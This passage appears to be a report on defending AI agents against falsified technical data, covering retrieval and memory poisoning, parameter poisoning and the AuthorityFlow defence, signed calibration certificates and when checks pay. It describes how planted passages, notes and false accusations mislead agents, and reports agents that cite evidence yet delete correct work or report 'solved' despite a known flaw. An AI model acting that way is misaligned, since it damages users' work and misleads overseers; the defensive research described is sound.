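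Reading passages separately has drawbacks even without an attack. The model has to run once per passage, and it can miss an answer that depends on two documents together, such as a current rating in one and a temperature correction in another. This matters less for a single value with a unit and a stated condition, which is the usual form of reference data. The agent can extract each source's value separately and compare them with ordinary code.

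Zhang and colleagues tested defences more broadly in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), running 13 attacks and seven defences on standard question sets and on expanded versions with more relevant text. The attacks were considerably less effective on the expanded versions, as one would expect if planted passages have to compete with more true ones. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that no current defence gave robust protection. Agents and other more elaborate retrieval systems also remained vulnerable.

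### Fact-checking as a procedure

RobustRAG compares whatever the retriever happens to return. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents should actively look for evidence about a suspicious claim, as a human fact-checker would. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which claims are worth checking, because checking all of them would be slow and expensive.
2. Search for evidence that supports or refutes the claim.
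3. Investigate how reliable the sources are.
4. Weigh the evidence and decide whether to believe the claim.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

For a datasheet, the second step might mean looking for the manufacturer's own copy, a published standard and a list of known errors. Schlichtkrull recommends consulting earlier fact-checks, since false claims tend to recur. The third step is useful when no second source for the value exists, because an agent can still find out that a website has no connection with the manufacturer. But it can mislead the agent if someone has falsified a page on a reputable site, since the site's reputation will then count in favour of the false value.

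Schlichtkrull tested the later steps on 19 models with 60 invented cases, ten each about charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each case, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The table shows how often five of the models included it, with the average for all 19 in the last row.

| Model | No help | With a refutation | With a warning about the source | With both |
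|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

The warning about the source was more effective than the refutation for every model, and the two together worked best. Larger models were not consistently better. When given a refutation, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, included 3.3% of the documents, while a version about 50 times its size included 20.0%.

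But Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings and gave them to the models, so the agents did not have to notice that a claim needed checking, find the evidence, or work out which of two conflicting sources was right. The results show that most models can use a correct refutation when given one, which is the easy part of the procedure. Shah and Ozgur's agents had access to true articles and often failed to use them.

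All 60 documents were misleading, so the test also can't measure how often a refutation would make a model reject an accurate document. A falsifier can write refutations too, and the article about the $8.7 million fine was in effect a false fact-check of the correct figure. A model that drops a document after reading one sentence against it might drop a genuine datasheet just as easily.

Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 competition in which the best automated systems for finding and judging evidence assessed only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Newer models may do better, but greater skill won't necessarily protect them from planted evidence. Du, Bosselut and Manning showed in 2022 that an attacker can mislead fact-checking systems by adding false documents to the collections they search. If a fact-checking agent searches the same web as the first agent, it may find the same planted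 pages and report that the 300 MPa figure has been confirmed. It needs at least one source that the falsifier could not have edited, such as a datasheet with the manufacturer's digital signature.

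## Tracing where a value came from

A digital signature can show who issued a datasheet and that nobody has changed it since. A defence based on this kind of evidence checks whether a value's source was entitled to set it, not whether the value looks true. Suppose the engineer's company requires all strength figures to come from its own materials library. An agent that follows this rule would reject both 300 MPa and 276 MPa if they came from a supplier's web page. It needs no knowledge of metals to do so, which makes the rule useful against false values that look ordinary.

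Defending an AI agent against falsified reference data depends on distinguishing a value's integrity, origin and truth. A value has integrity if nobody has changed it since its source issued it. Its origin is the person or organisation that issued it. It is true if it matches the physical property it describes.

| Sheet for 6061-T6 | Unchanged since issue? | Issuer known? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
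| Manufacturer's signed sheet, 276 MPa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sheet after an intruder enters 300 MPa | No, and the signature no longer matches | Not provable | No |
| Anonymous web page, 276 MPa | Impossible to tell | No | Yes |
| Signed sheet from a manufacturer that invented its test results | Yes | Yes | No |

### Signed calibration certificates

Signed technical data is best developed for measuring instruments. A calibration laboratory compares an instrument, such as a thermometer, with a more accurate reference and issues a certificate stating how far its readings are off. PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, has developed a machine-readable version of this certificate, described in its *Digital Calibration Certificate (DCC)*. The digital version puts the results into labelled fields, so software can read each value without interpreting a PDF. PTB says cryptographic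 signatures protect the certificate's integrity and authenticity.

German laboratories can add an electronic seal, which works like a company stamp, to the files they send customers. The laboratory's software computes a checksum, a short code that depends on every character in the file, and encrypts it with a private key that only the laboratory should have. The customer's software decrypts the checksum with the matching public key and computes a new one from the file it received. If someone has changed even one digit, the two checksums differ.

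The *FAQ on the digital accreditation symbol* from DAkkS, the German body that accredits laboratories, explains that software can also use the seal to confirm that the laboratory held a valid accreditation for that type of work when it sealed the file. An agent could run this check in code before it reads any of the figures. It should not rely on a sentence in the document saying that the file is signed, because a falsifier can write that too.

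Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The seal costs a laboratory €469 a year plus tax, and an outside sealing service typically charges 12 cents per document for 10,000 documents a year, according to a talk in PTB's *6th International DCC-Conference Proceedings* (2026). But adoption is still early, and use is voluntary. DAkkS's *Digital accreditation symbol and digital calibration certificate* dates the first trials to March 2023 and general availability to 30 March 2024.

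From 1 January 2027, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim will accept only digital certificates for the 150,000 calibrations that 60 outside laboratories perform for it each year. PTB's *DCC-Launch 2027* lists certificates for four kinds of measurement as ready and twelve more as due by autumn 2026. The US standards institute NIST, which offers between 400 and 500 calibration services, said at PTB's conference that the services' many report and data formats made the conversion daunting.

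At the same conference, Gisa Foyer of PTB reported a test in which seven laboratories turned the same written information into digital certificates. In the simplest task, a certificate for one weight, only 56% of the relevant information was both findable and correct. Typing errors in field labels and units caused most of the failures. Validation software can detect most such mistakes, but a seal can't, because it protects the contents whether or not they are correct.

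The seal has other gaps. Only accredited bodies can use it, and only on documents such as test reports and calibration certificates, so it doesn't cover a manufacturer's ordinary datasheet. A document sealed in 2024 stays valid after the seal's own certificate expires, so a falsifier who can't alter a sealed document may still be able to pass off a superseded one as current. The laboratory receives its private key as a file by email and a PIN by text message, and anyone who obtains both can seal false results in the laboratory's name.

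### Deciding who may set which value

An agent that knows where a value came from still has to decide whether to trust that source for that kind of value. A guest's review is a reasonable source for the quality of a hotel's breakfast but not for the hotel's address. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a defence called AuthorityFlow around this distinction. It targets what they call parameter poisoning, in which an attacker leaves the agent's intended action alone but changes one of its details. For example, the user asks for a bank transfer and the agent makes it, but to an account number the attacker supplied.

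AuthorityFlow works between the agent and its tools, with the help of a second language model:

1. It splits everything the agent has read into passages that share an origin and rates each as high, low or unknown in authority. A single tool return may contain both an address that the booking site maintains and reviews that anyone can write. A passage can't raise its own rating by claiming to be official.
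2. From the user's request, the tool descriptions and these ratings, it decides which passage may support which fact. For a task T, it sets A(r, f) to 1 if passage r may support fact f, and to 0 if not. It then freezes these permissions, before it examines the values that the agent wants to use.
3. When the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow lists the facts behind each argument, including intermediate ones, and links each fact to the passages that serve as evidence.
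4. It accepts a fact only if the evidence really supports it and every passage in that evidence has permission to do so. The call goes ahead only if all the facts behind its critical arguments pass.

For the bracket, the agent might call a sizing tool with an allowable stress of 200 MPa. A search for this number in the sources would find nothing, because it is a yield strength of 300 MPa divided by a safety factor of 1.5. Tracing these two inputs shows that the engineer set the safety factor and that the yield strength came from a supplier's page. If the engineer specified the company library as the source for strengths in the request, AuthorityFlow should block the call.

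If the request is only "size a bracket in 6061-T6", the permissions are guesswork. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that vague requests and incomplete tool descriptions make the boundaries uncertain. A company would probably have to state in advance which sources may supply strengths, ratings and procedures.

### How well it stopped false parameters

The test used 144 pairs of cases, each pair being the same task with and without planted false information. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that the agent actually made. The table shows results for agents running on the model Qwen3.6-27B.

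| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 2.78% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 91.67% | 20.83% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 25.69% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% | 44.44% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
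| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

MELON, sandwiching and spotlighting mainly guard against injected instructions. Spotlighting marks outside text to help the model treat it as data. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and checks for tool calls that still occur. Neither is well suited to stopping an attack that supplies the wrong account when the user requests a payment. DRIFT did better, probably because it also derives limits on the arguments of tool calls.

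CaMeL, a system from 2025, bases its plan on the user's request alone and attaches rules to each piece of data that limit where it may go. It let through one attack in 144, but the agent finished fewer than half of its tasks when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues ran the rival systems as published or with default settings, so rules written for these tasks might have let more legitimate work through.

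AuthorityFlow is a compromise between these results. Without an attack, it made the agent fail 11 of the 130 tasks the agent could otherwise complete. Under attack, it mostly stopped the agent before the task was finished, until Wang and colleagues added a repair step that proposes a new value and checks it again. With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthorityFlow cut the attack success rate from 57.64% to 5.56%, but the task completion rate without an attack also fell, from 81.94% to 73.61%.

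When the check on whether a source had permission was removed, attacks succeeded in 62.50% of cases, even though the system still checked that the evidence supported the value. A check on support alone will pass a false value if a false datasheet supports it. When the system instead gave each source one fixed level of trust for every purpose, attacks remained rare, but the agent completed only 59.72% of tasks that involved no attack. The quality of the second model also affected the results, and 24.31% of attacks succeeded with Llama-3.3-70B in that role.

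These cases concern payments, travel bookings, messages and office work, and none involves engineering data. A bank keeps a protected list of payees, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change such records. An engineer has an equivalent only if someone maintains a trusted library. If an intruder edits the library's sheet for 6061-T6, AuthorityFlow will accept the false 300 MPa because an authorised source supports it. Wang and colleagues also leave to future work the question of how well the second model withstands text written to mislead it.

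### Origins that get lost in memory

Tracing a value is harder when the agent takes it from its own notes. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how a few false notes affect a memory system made by his own company. An agent answered 120 questions from long chat histories stored in the system. For each question, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that plainly stated a wrong answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

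The system screens everything before storing it. In a standard test, it caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions, but it rejected none of the 360 false notes because they contained no instructions.

The system's other defence ranks notes partly by the channel through which they arrived. In simplified form, the score of a note is

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust

where trust is 0.7 for notes from the user's own conversations and 0 for notes from untrusted channels, such as web pages. A genuine note therefore stays ahead of a false one only if the false one's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the product's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this margin is 0.175. The false notes copied the wording of the questions and gained an advantage of 0.32, so the default setting made no measurable difference.

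Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which widens the margin to 0.544, and tried them on three versions of the memory.

| Content of the memory | Accuracy without ranking by trust | Accuracy with the stronger ranking |
|---|---|---|
| False notes untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False notes and many harmless notes untrusted | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false notes, but the true answers untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

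The second result overstates how well the defence works, because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer and removing them also removed distractions. In the third version, the stronger ranking excluded every note that contained an answer, though in most cases the agent admitted that it didn't know. An agent that looks up datasheets on the web is closer to this third version, since true and false values reach it through the same untrusted channel and a label for the channel can't show which value is right. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted notes among those the agent retrieves, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

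All of this assumes the labels are still correct, but an agent can easily destroy them in ordinary work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an untrusted value comes to look trustworthy. The agent may rewrite a web page as a note that doesn't mention the page. It may pass 300 MPa from such a page through a trusted tool, such as a unit converter, and store the resulting 43.5 ksi as the tool's output. Or an attacker may plant several items that agree, so they seem to confirm one another.

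Louck's remedy is to make sure that no such step can raise a value's standing. If D(x) is the authority that a defence gives to item x, and t is any combination of these three steps, the defence must satisfy

D(t(x)) ≤ D(x)

A monitor outside the model records where each item came from when it enters the agent's memory, based on the channel it arrived through and never on its text. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that took the item as input. The agent can't base a payment or another consequential action on an untrusted value unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

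Across eight models, attacks using the three steps succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 47% against a defence that tracks how each note was derived. With the new monitor, none succeeded in 192 trials of each step. The monitor still allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. Louck also had a program check all 3,270 states of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it found no violations.

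The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its answers. An agent that writes 300 MPa in a report for an engineer has not paid, ordered or changed anything, so the monitor lets the figure through, ideally with a label showing its origin. That label protects the bracket only if the engineer reads it. The guarantee also depends on the monitor labelling each channel correctly, and false data from a trusted supplier still gets a trusted label.

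### When the entitled source lies

Two failed satellite launches show what such a supplier can do. In 2009 and 2011, Taurus XL rockets carrying the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and the Glory satellite failed because the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during ascent, did not separate. NASA reported at the time that the board investigating the first failure had listed four possible causes. After the second, NASA's investigators found that one of the fairing's side rails had not fully fractured, but could not establish why.

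In 2019, NASA named faulty aluminium from the supplier Sapa Profiles as the root cause of both failures. The metal was part of a joint that small explosive charges were supposed to break. Sapa had altered test results and sent false certificates to the rocket's manufacturer. NASA put the loss at more than $700 million and years of scientific work.

The certificates reported results from tensile tests, which stretch a metal sample until it breaks and are also used to measure yield strength. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, in *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, Sapa's staff falsified thousands of certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years. From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager led a scheme to change failing numbers by hand before someone typed them onto the certificates. From about 2002 to 2015, the testing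 laboratory's supervisor led a second scheme to alter results in the company's computers. The supervisor went to prison for three years. The company admitted the falsification but disputes that its metal caused the launch failures, and the settlement did not determine liability.

These certificates would have passed every provenance check. Sapa had issued them, and nobody had changed them since. Sapa was also the party entitled to report the results, because NASA requires and pays suppliers to test and certify certain components. An electronic seal would have made the false numbers look more reliable. It would have helped mainly after the discovery, when customers could have used it to prove which certificates came from the laboratory.

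If the testing machine had signed each reading when it was taken, staff could not have changed the number afterwards, on paper or in the computer, without leaving a mismatch. As part of its reforms, the company installed equipment that automates the tests. But the supervisor had also told employees to run the machines too fast and to cut samples in ways that broke the testing rules. A signing machine would have put valid signatures on those results too.

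The metal itself was the only evidence that Sapa's staff could not falsify. A customer could have cut a sample from a delivery and tested it, but NASA says it "is not able to retest every single component". The staff had falsified results partly to hide the metal's uneven quality, so a good sample from one delivery would have shown little about the next.

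## Deciding what to check and what to do with a doubt

An agent can't verify every figure it reads, just as NASA can't retest every component it buys. Designing one bracket may require looking up a dozen values, and checking them all could cost more than the bracket is worth. Schlichtkrull's fact-checking procedure starts by selecting the claims to check. An agent can choose which technical values to check by how much harm an error in each would do.

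### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability that a value is false, d the share of false values that the check catches, and L the average loss when the agent uses a false one. Running the check costs c. It also flags a share f of correct values, and each of these false alarms costs F to sort out. The check pays when

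p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Suppose 1% of values are false, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of correct values. If the check costs $1 and each false alarm costs $20 of an engineer's time, checking costs about $2 per value on average. Since the check catches a false value in 0.8% of cases, it is worth running if an uncaught false value would cost more than about $250 on average.

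The yield strength easily passes this test because it decides the bracket's safety margin. If a false figure has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a failure that costs $100,000, L is $2,000, and a $2 check prevents an expected loss of $16. Changing Poisson's ratio ν from 0.33 to 0.30 alters the calculated bending of a wide plate by only about 2%, because the plate's stiffness is proportional to 1/(1 − ν²). If the worst consequence is $5 of wasted metal, the check prevents an expected loss of 4 cents.

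An agent can find out which values matter without knowing the true ones, by repeating its calculation with different inputs. Suppose the bracket needs a plate 4.1 mm thick at a yield strength of 300 MPa, but the workshop stocks only 6 mm plate. For a plate in bending, the strength needed falls with the square of the thickness, so the thicker plate keeps the full safety factor down to a yield strength of

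300 × (4.1/6)² = 140 MPa

Even the much weaker T4 version of the alloy, which yields at about 145 MPa, would be strong enough, so the agent can skip checking the yield strength. But if the workshop machines the plate down to 4.1 mm, that value is the first one to check.

The weak point of the rule is p, because nobody has measured how often reference data is falsified. Honest errors also count toward p, and they are far more common than falsification. The probability is higher for a page that anyone can edit or a figure that a seller gains by inflating. The agent should judge a value's importance from its own calculation, because a falsifier can easily add a note to a datasheet saying that the yield strength is not critical.

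### How much a flag proves

With the same rates, most flagged values are correct. The table follows 10,000 values through two independent checks.

| | False values | Correct values | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flagged by both checks | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

When there are 99 correct values for every false one, a check that catches 80% of false values and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones produces about six times as many false alarms as real detections. Each flag multiplies the odds that a value is false by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (d/f), which is 16 here. One flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99, and a second flag from an independent check with the same rates raises them to 256:99.

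An agent that rejected every value with a single flag would be wrong roughly six times out of seven. But the first flag raises p from 1% to 14%, which makes another check easier to justify. If a check costs $1 and a false alarm costs $20, the second check is worthwhile when a false value would cost more than about $17, compared with $250 for the first. This favours running a cheap check on many values and a better one on those it flags.

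If the agent requires two flags, it misses 36 of the 100 false values. It could instead run both checks on every value and act on either flag. It would then catch 96 of the false values, but it would also flag about 965 correct ones.

The rise to 72% depends on the two checks making their mistakes independently. If the second check uses the same model and the same question, it may flag the same 575 values again, and the probability that a flagged value is false stays at 14%. Partial dependence can also remove most of the gain. Suppose both checks tend to confuse typical strengths with minimum strengths, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. About 248 correct values and 64 false ones then have two flags, so a value with two flags is false only 21% of the time.

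All these percentages depend on the base rate. If only one value in 1,000 is false, a value flagged once has a 1.6% chance of being false, and a value with two independent flags has a 20% chance. An agent should therefore report which check failed and by how much, rather than a precise probability of falsification that it has no way of knowing.

### Small errors and hard limits

A check with a tolerance misses small falsifications, which is often acceptable because they usually do less harm. Suppose an agent has a trusted strength of 276 MPa and flags any figure more than 10% away from it. The highest false value that passes is about 304 MPa, which reduces the bracket's safety factor from 1.5 to 1.36. A falsifier who knows the tolerance can always avoid detection by staying within it, but the check still keeps the bracket from failing.

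Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues based a method for evaluating detectors on this idea in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and always stays just below its alarm threshold. The detection rate is then always zero, so it can't show which detector is better. They instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push the system per minute or second, and compare this with the average time between false alarms.

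The detectors predict each sensor reading from a model of the physical process and calculate r, the difference between the reading and the prediction. A simple test raises an alarm when a single difference exceeds a threshold. A test with memory keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − δ)

Here δ is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the alarm sounds when the running total S exceeds its own threshold. The simple test lets an attacker add an error as large as its threshold to every reading. With the running total, the attacker can raise S to its threshold once, but must then keep each error to at most δ.

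Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests in a room-sized experimental water treatment plant. The controller stops filling a tank when the sensor reports a level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. An attacker makes the reported level rise slightly more slowly than the real one. Each reading is close to the prediction, but the errors add up, and the tank can overflow before the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. The simple test prevented the overflow only with thresholds so tight that they caused many false alarms. The running total prevented it at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

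Another attack made the water more acidic, which damages filters, pipes and probes once the pH falls below 5. With the most accurate of three models, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to lower the pH that far, compared with less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

A datasheet has no stream of readings, but small errors can still accumulate within one calculation. Suppose the safety factor is proportional to each of five looked-up values, and a falsifier shifts all five by 9% in the dangerous direction. Every value passes a 10% tolerance, yet the safety factor falls to

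1.5 / 1.09⁵ = 0.97

and the bracket deforms under its intended load. An agent could guard against this by adding up the deviations that point towards danger, much as the running total does. There appears to be no published test of such a check on agents that look up technical data.

A small change can also do great harm if a hard limit is close. Heat treaters hold the aluminium alloy 2024 at about 495 °C before they quench it, and parts of the alloy begin to melt at about 502 °C. Changing 495 to 510 raises the figure by only 3%, but heating the part to that temperature permanently ruins it. The false temperature looks normal for an aluminium alloy, since 6061 goes into the furnace at about 530 °C. A fixed tolerance of 10% would miss this change, so the tolerance has to be based on the distance to the nearest limit, which here is seven degrees.

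### Choosing a response

An agent that doubts a value can use it with a warning, replace it with a more cautious one, look for another source, or stop and ask. The best choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the result and on how much harm a delay would cause.

Using the value with a warning suits work that a person will review before anyone acts on it, such as a first sketch of the bracket. It is a poor choice for a heat treatment that starts automatically.

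A cautious value lets the agent continue working without settling which source is right. If one sheet lists 300 MPa and another 276, the agent can design for the standard minimum of about 240. This lowers the allowed stress from 200 to 160 MPa and makes the plate about 12% thicker than a design based on 300. For a single bracket, the extra material probably costs less than investigating the discrepancy.

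However, which direction is cautious depends on the part. The joint on the Taurus XL rocket was supposed to break, so the safe assumption would have been that its strength was high. A drug dose can do harm if it is too low or too high. If the order of two steps in a procedure is in doubt, there may be no cautious version. A falsifier can also exploit an agent's habit of assuming cautious values by planting values that are too low, which makes every product heavier and more expensive. The agent should therefore state that it substituted a cautious value and keep the original in its record.

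If the agent can reach a source that the suspected falsifier could not have changed, its best response is to check that source. Searching the same web again often isn't enough, as Yang and colleagues showed when they tested verification prompts.

Stopping to ask is appropriate before an irreversible action, but false alarms limit how often an agent can do it. An agent that reads 100 values for a job, at the rates used above, will raise about six flags, five of them false alarms. An engineer who gets six questions per job will soon approve them without looking. If the agent asks only after a second independent check has also failed, it will average fewer than one question per job.

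Whatever the agent chooses, the doubt has to appear in the output that the next system reads. Suppose one agent looks up the yield strength, a program calculates the thickness, and another agent orders the metal. If the first agent writes "this figure seems high" in its reasoning but passes on only 300, the program doesn't receive the warning. The warning is lost in the same way when a model describes a flaw in a problem but reports the status "solved".

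One remedy is to send the value with its unit, source and test condition, a status such as "unverified", and the reason for the doubt. The thickness calculated from it must carry the same status, and the ordering system must hold any order that depends on an unverified value. Holding the order is essential because a warning alone barely changed the outcome in Dip and colleagues' tests.

### When the doubt is misplaced

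An agent can also do damage by doubting something correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested what agents do when somebody falsely blames their finished work for a problem.

Each of the 365 tasks begins with work known to be correct. The agent either inherits it, with a record of the reasons behind it, or completes and verifies it during the test. The agent is then told that the work is wrong, for example in a message or in the project's files. The facts that would refute this claim are on an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Afterwards, a program replays a fixed set of events to check whether anything has broken.

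In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent can see that someone approved the certificate and that no replacement exists, so removing it would shut down encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed it anyway. In a replay of 60 connection attempts, every attempt succeeds with the certificate in place and fails without it. Given the same evidence, three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to verify it.

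The table shows six of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Weaker models mostly admitted fault and then made the damaging change, while stronger ones more often had the evidence and acted against it. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence for the existing work and then damaged it, and these runs make up more than half of its failures. Almost all the models made less use of the evidence when they had completed and verified the work minutes earlier than when they had inherited it.

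The accusation worked especially well when it appeared in the project's own files, where the agent accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs. A falsifier could attack reference data the same way, without altering any figure, by leaving a note in the project folder that the library's 276 MPa is out of date. That might be enough to make an agent replace the value.

Mao and colleagues tested three defences on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Without a defence, the two models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. The first defence was a written rule that the agent must have new evidence it can check independently before it deletes or reverses verified work. This reduced the rate to 13.2%. The second was a software gate that blocked these changes until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced the rate to 11.9%. The third was a version of the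 gate that switched on only when the agent's recent behaviour suggested a false confession or neglect of the evidence, and it reduced the rate to 10.8%.

These rules suit reference data too. An agent that has confirmed 276 MPa in the company library should need more than an assertion to change the figure. But the same rule would protect a false value that the agent had mistakenly recorded as verified. The study can't show how serious this problem is, because every accusation in it was false, so even an agent that ignored all criticism would have damaged nothing. A test that mixed false accusations with justified ones would be more informative, and Mao and colleagues suggest extending the benchmark in that direction.

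### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. The documents' clearest rules about outside text cover instructions found in that text, but falsified reference data doesn't contain instructions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models (Askell and Carlsmith, *Claude's Constitution*) asks Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It mostly leaves Claude to judge whether the content itself is reliable. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. The constitution also mentions that Anthropic may issue separate guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability.

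A supplier's professional-looking datasheet falls between these two examples. It has none of the signs of a low-quality website, and a single altered figure leaves no clear evidence of a fault.

In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also list unnecessary caveats, and checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, among the things Claude should avoid. They also want Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. These passages fit the expected-loss rule quite well, but the model has to work out for itself when a doubt is worth raising. Questioning every density and Poisson's ratio would be annoying and not much safer, whereas a question before an irreversible heat treatment is easy to justify.

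OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command, which sets whose instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged. The first version, from 2024, gave tools the lowest priority. A passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and requires the model to treat any instructions in them as information. Under this rule, the model shouldn't obey instructions it finds on a web page, but the rule doesn't settle whether the model should use a yield strength of 300 MPa that it finds there.

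According to Mowshowitz, the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists third-party manipulation as one of three main sources of risk. Under this version, the model should also ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative, and both are sensible responses to a doubtful figure. The German news site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that a new section covers how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools.

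Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic's constitution contains a similar caution. An operator who wants an agent to stop at an unverified strength should therefore write that rule into the agent's instructions and enforce it in the surrounding software.
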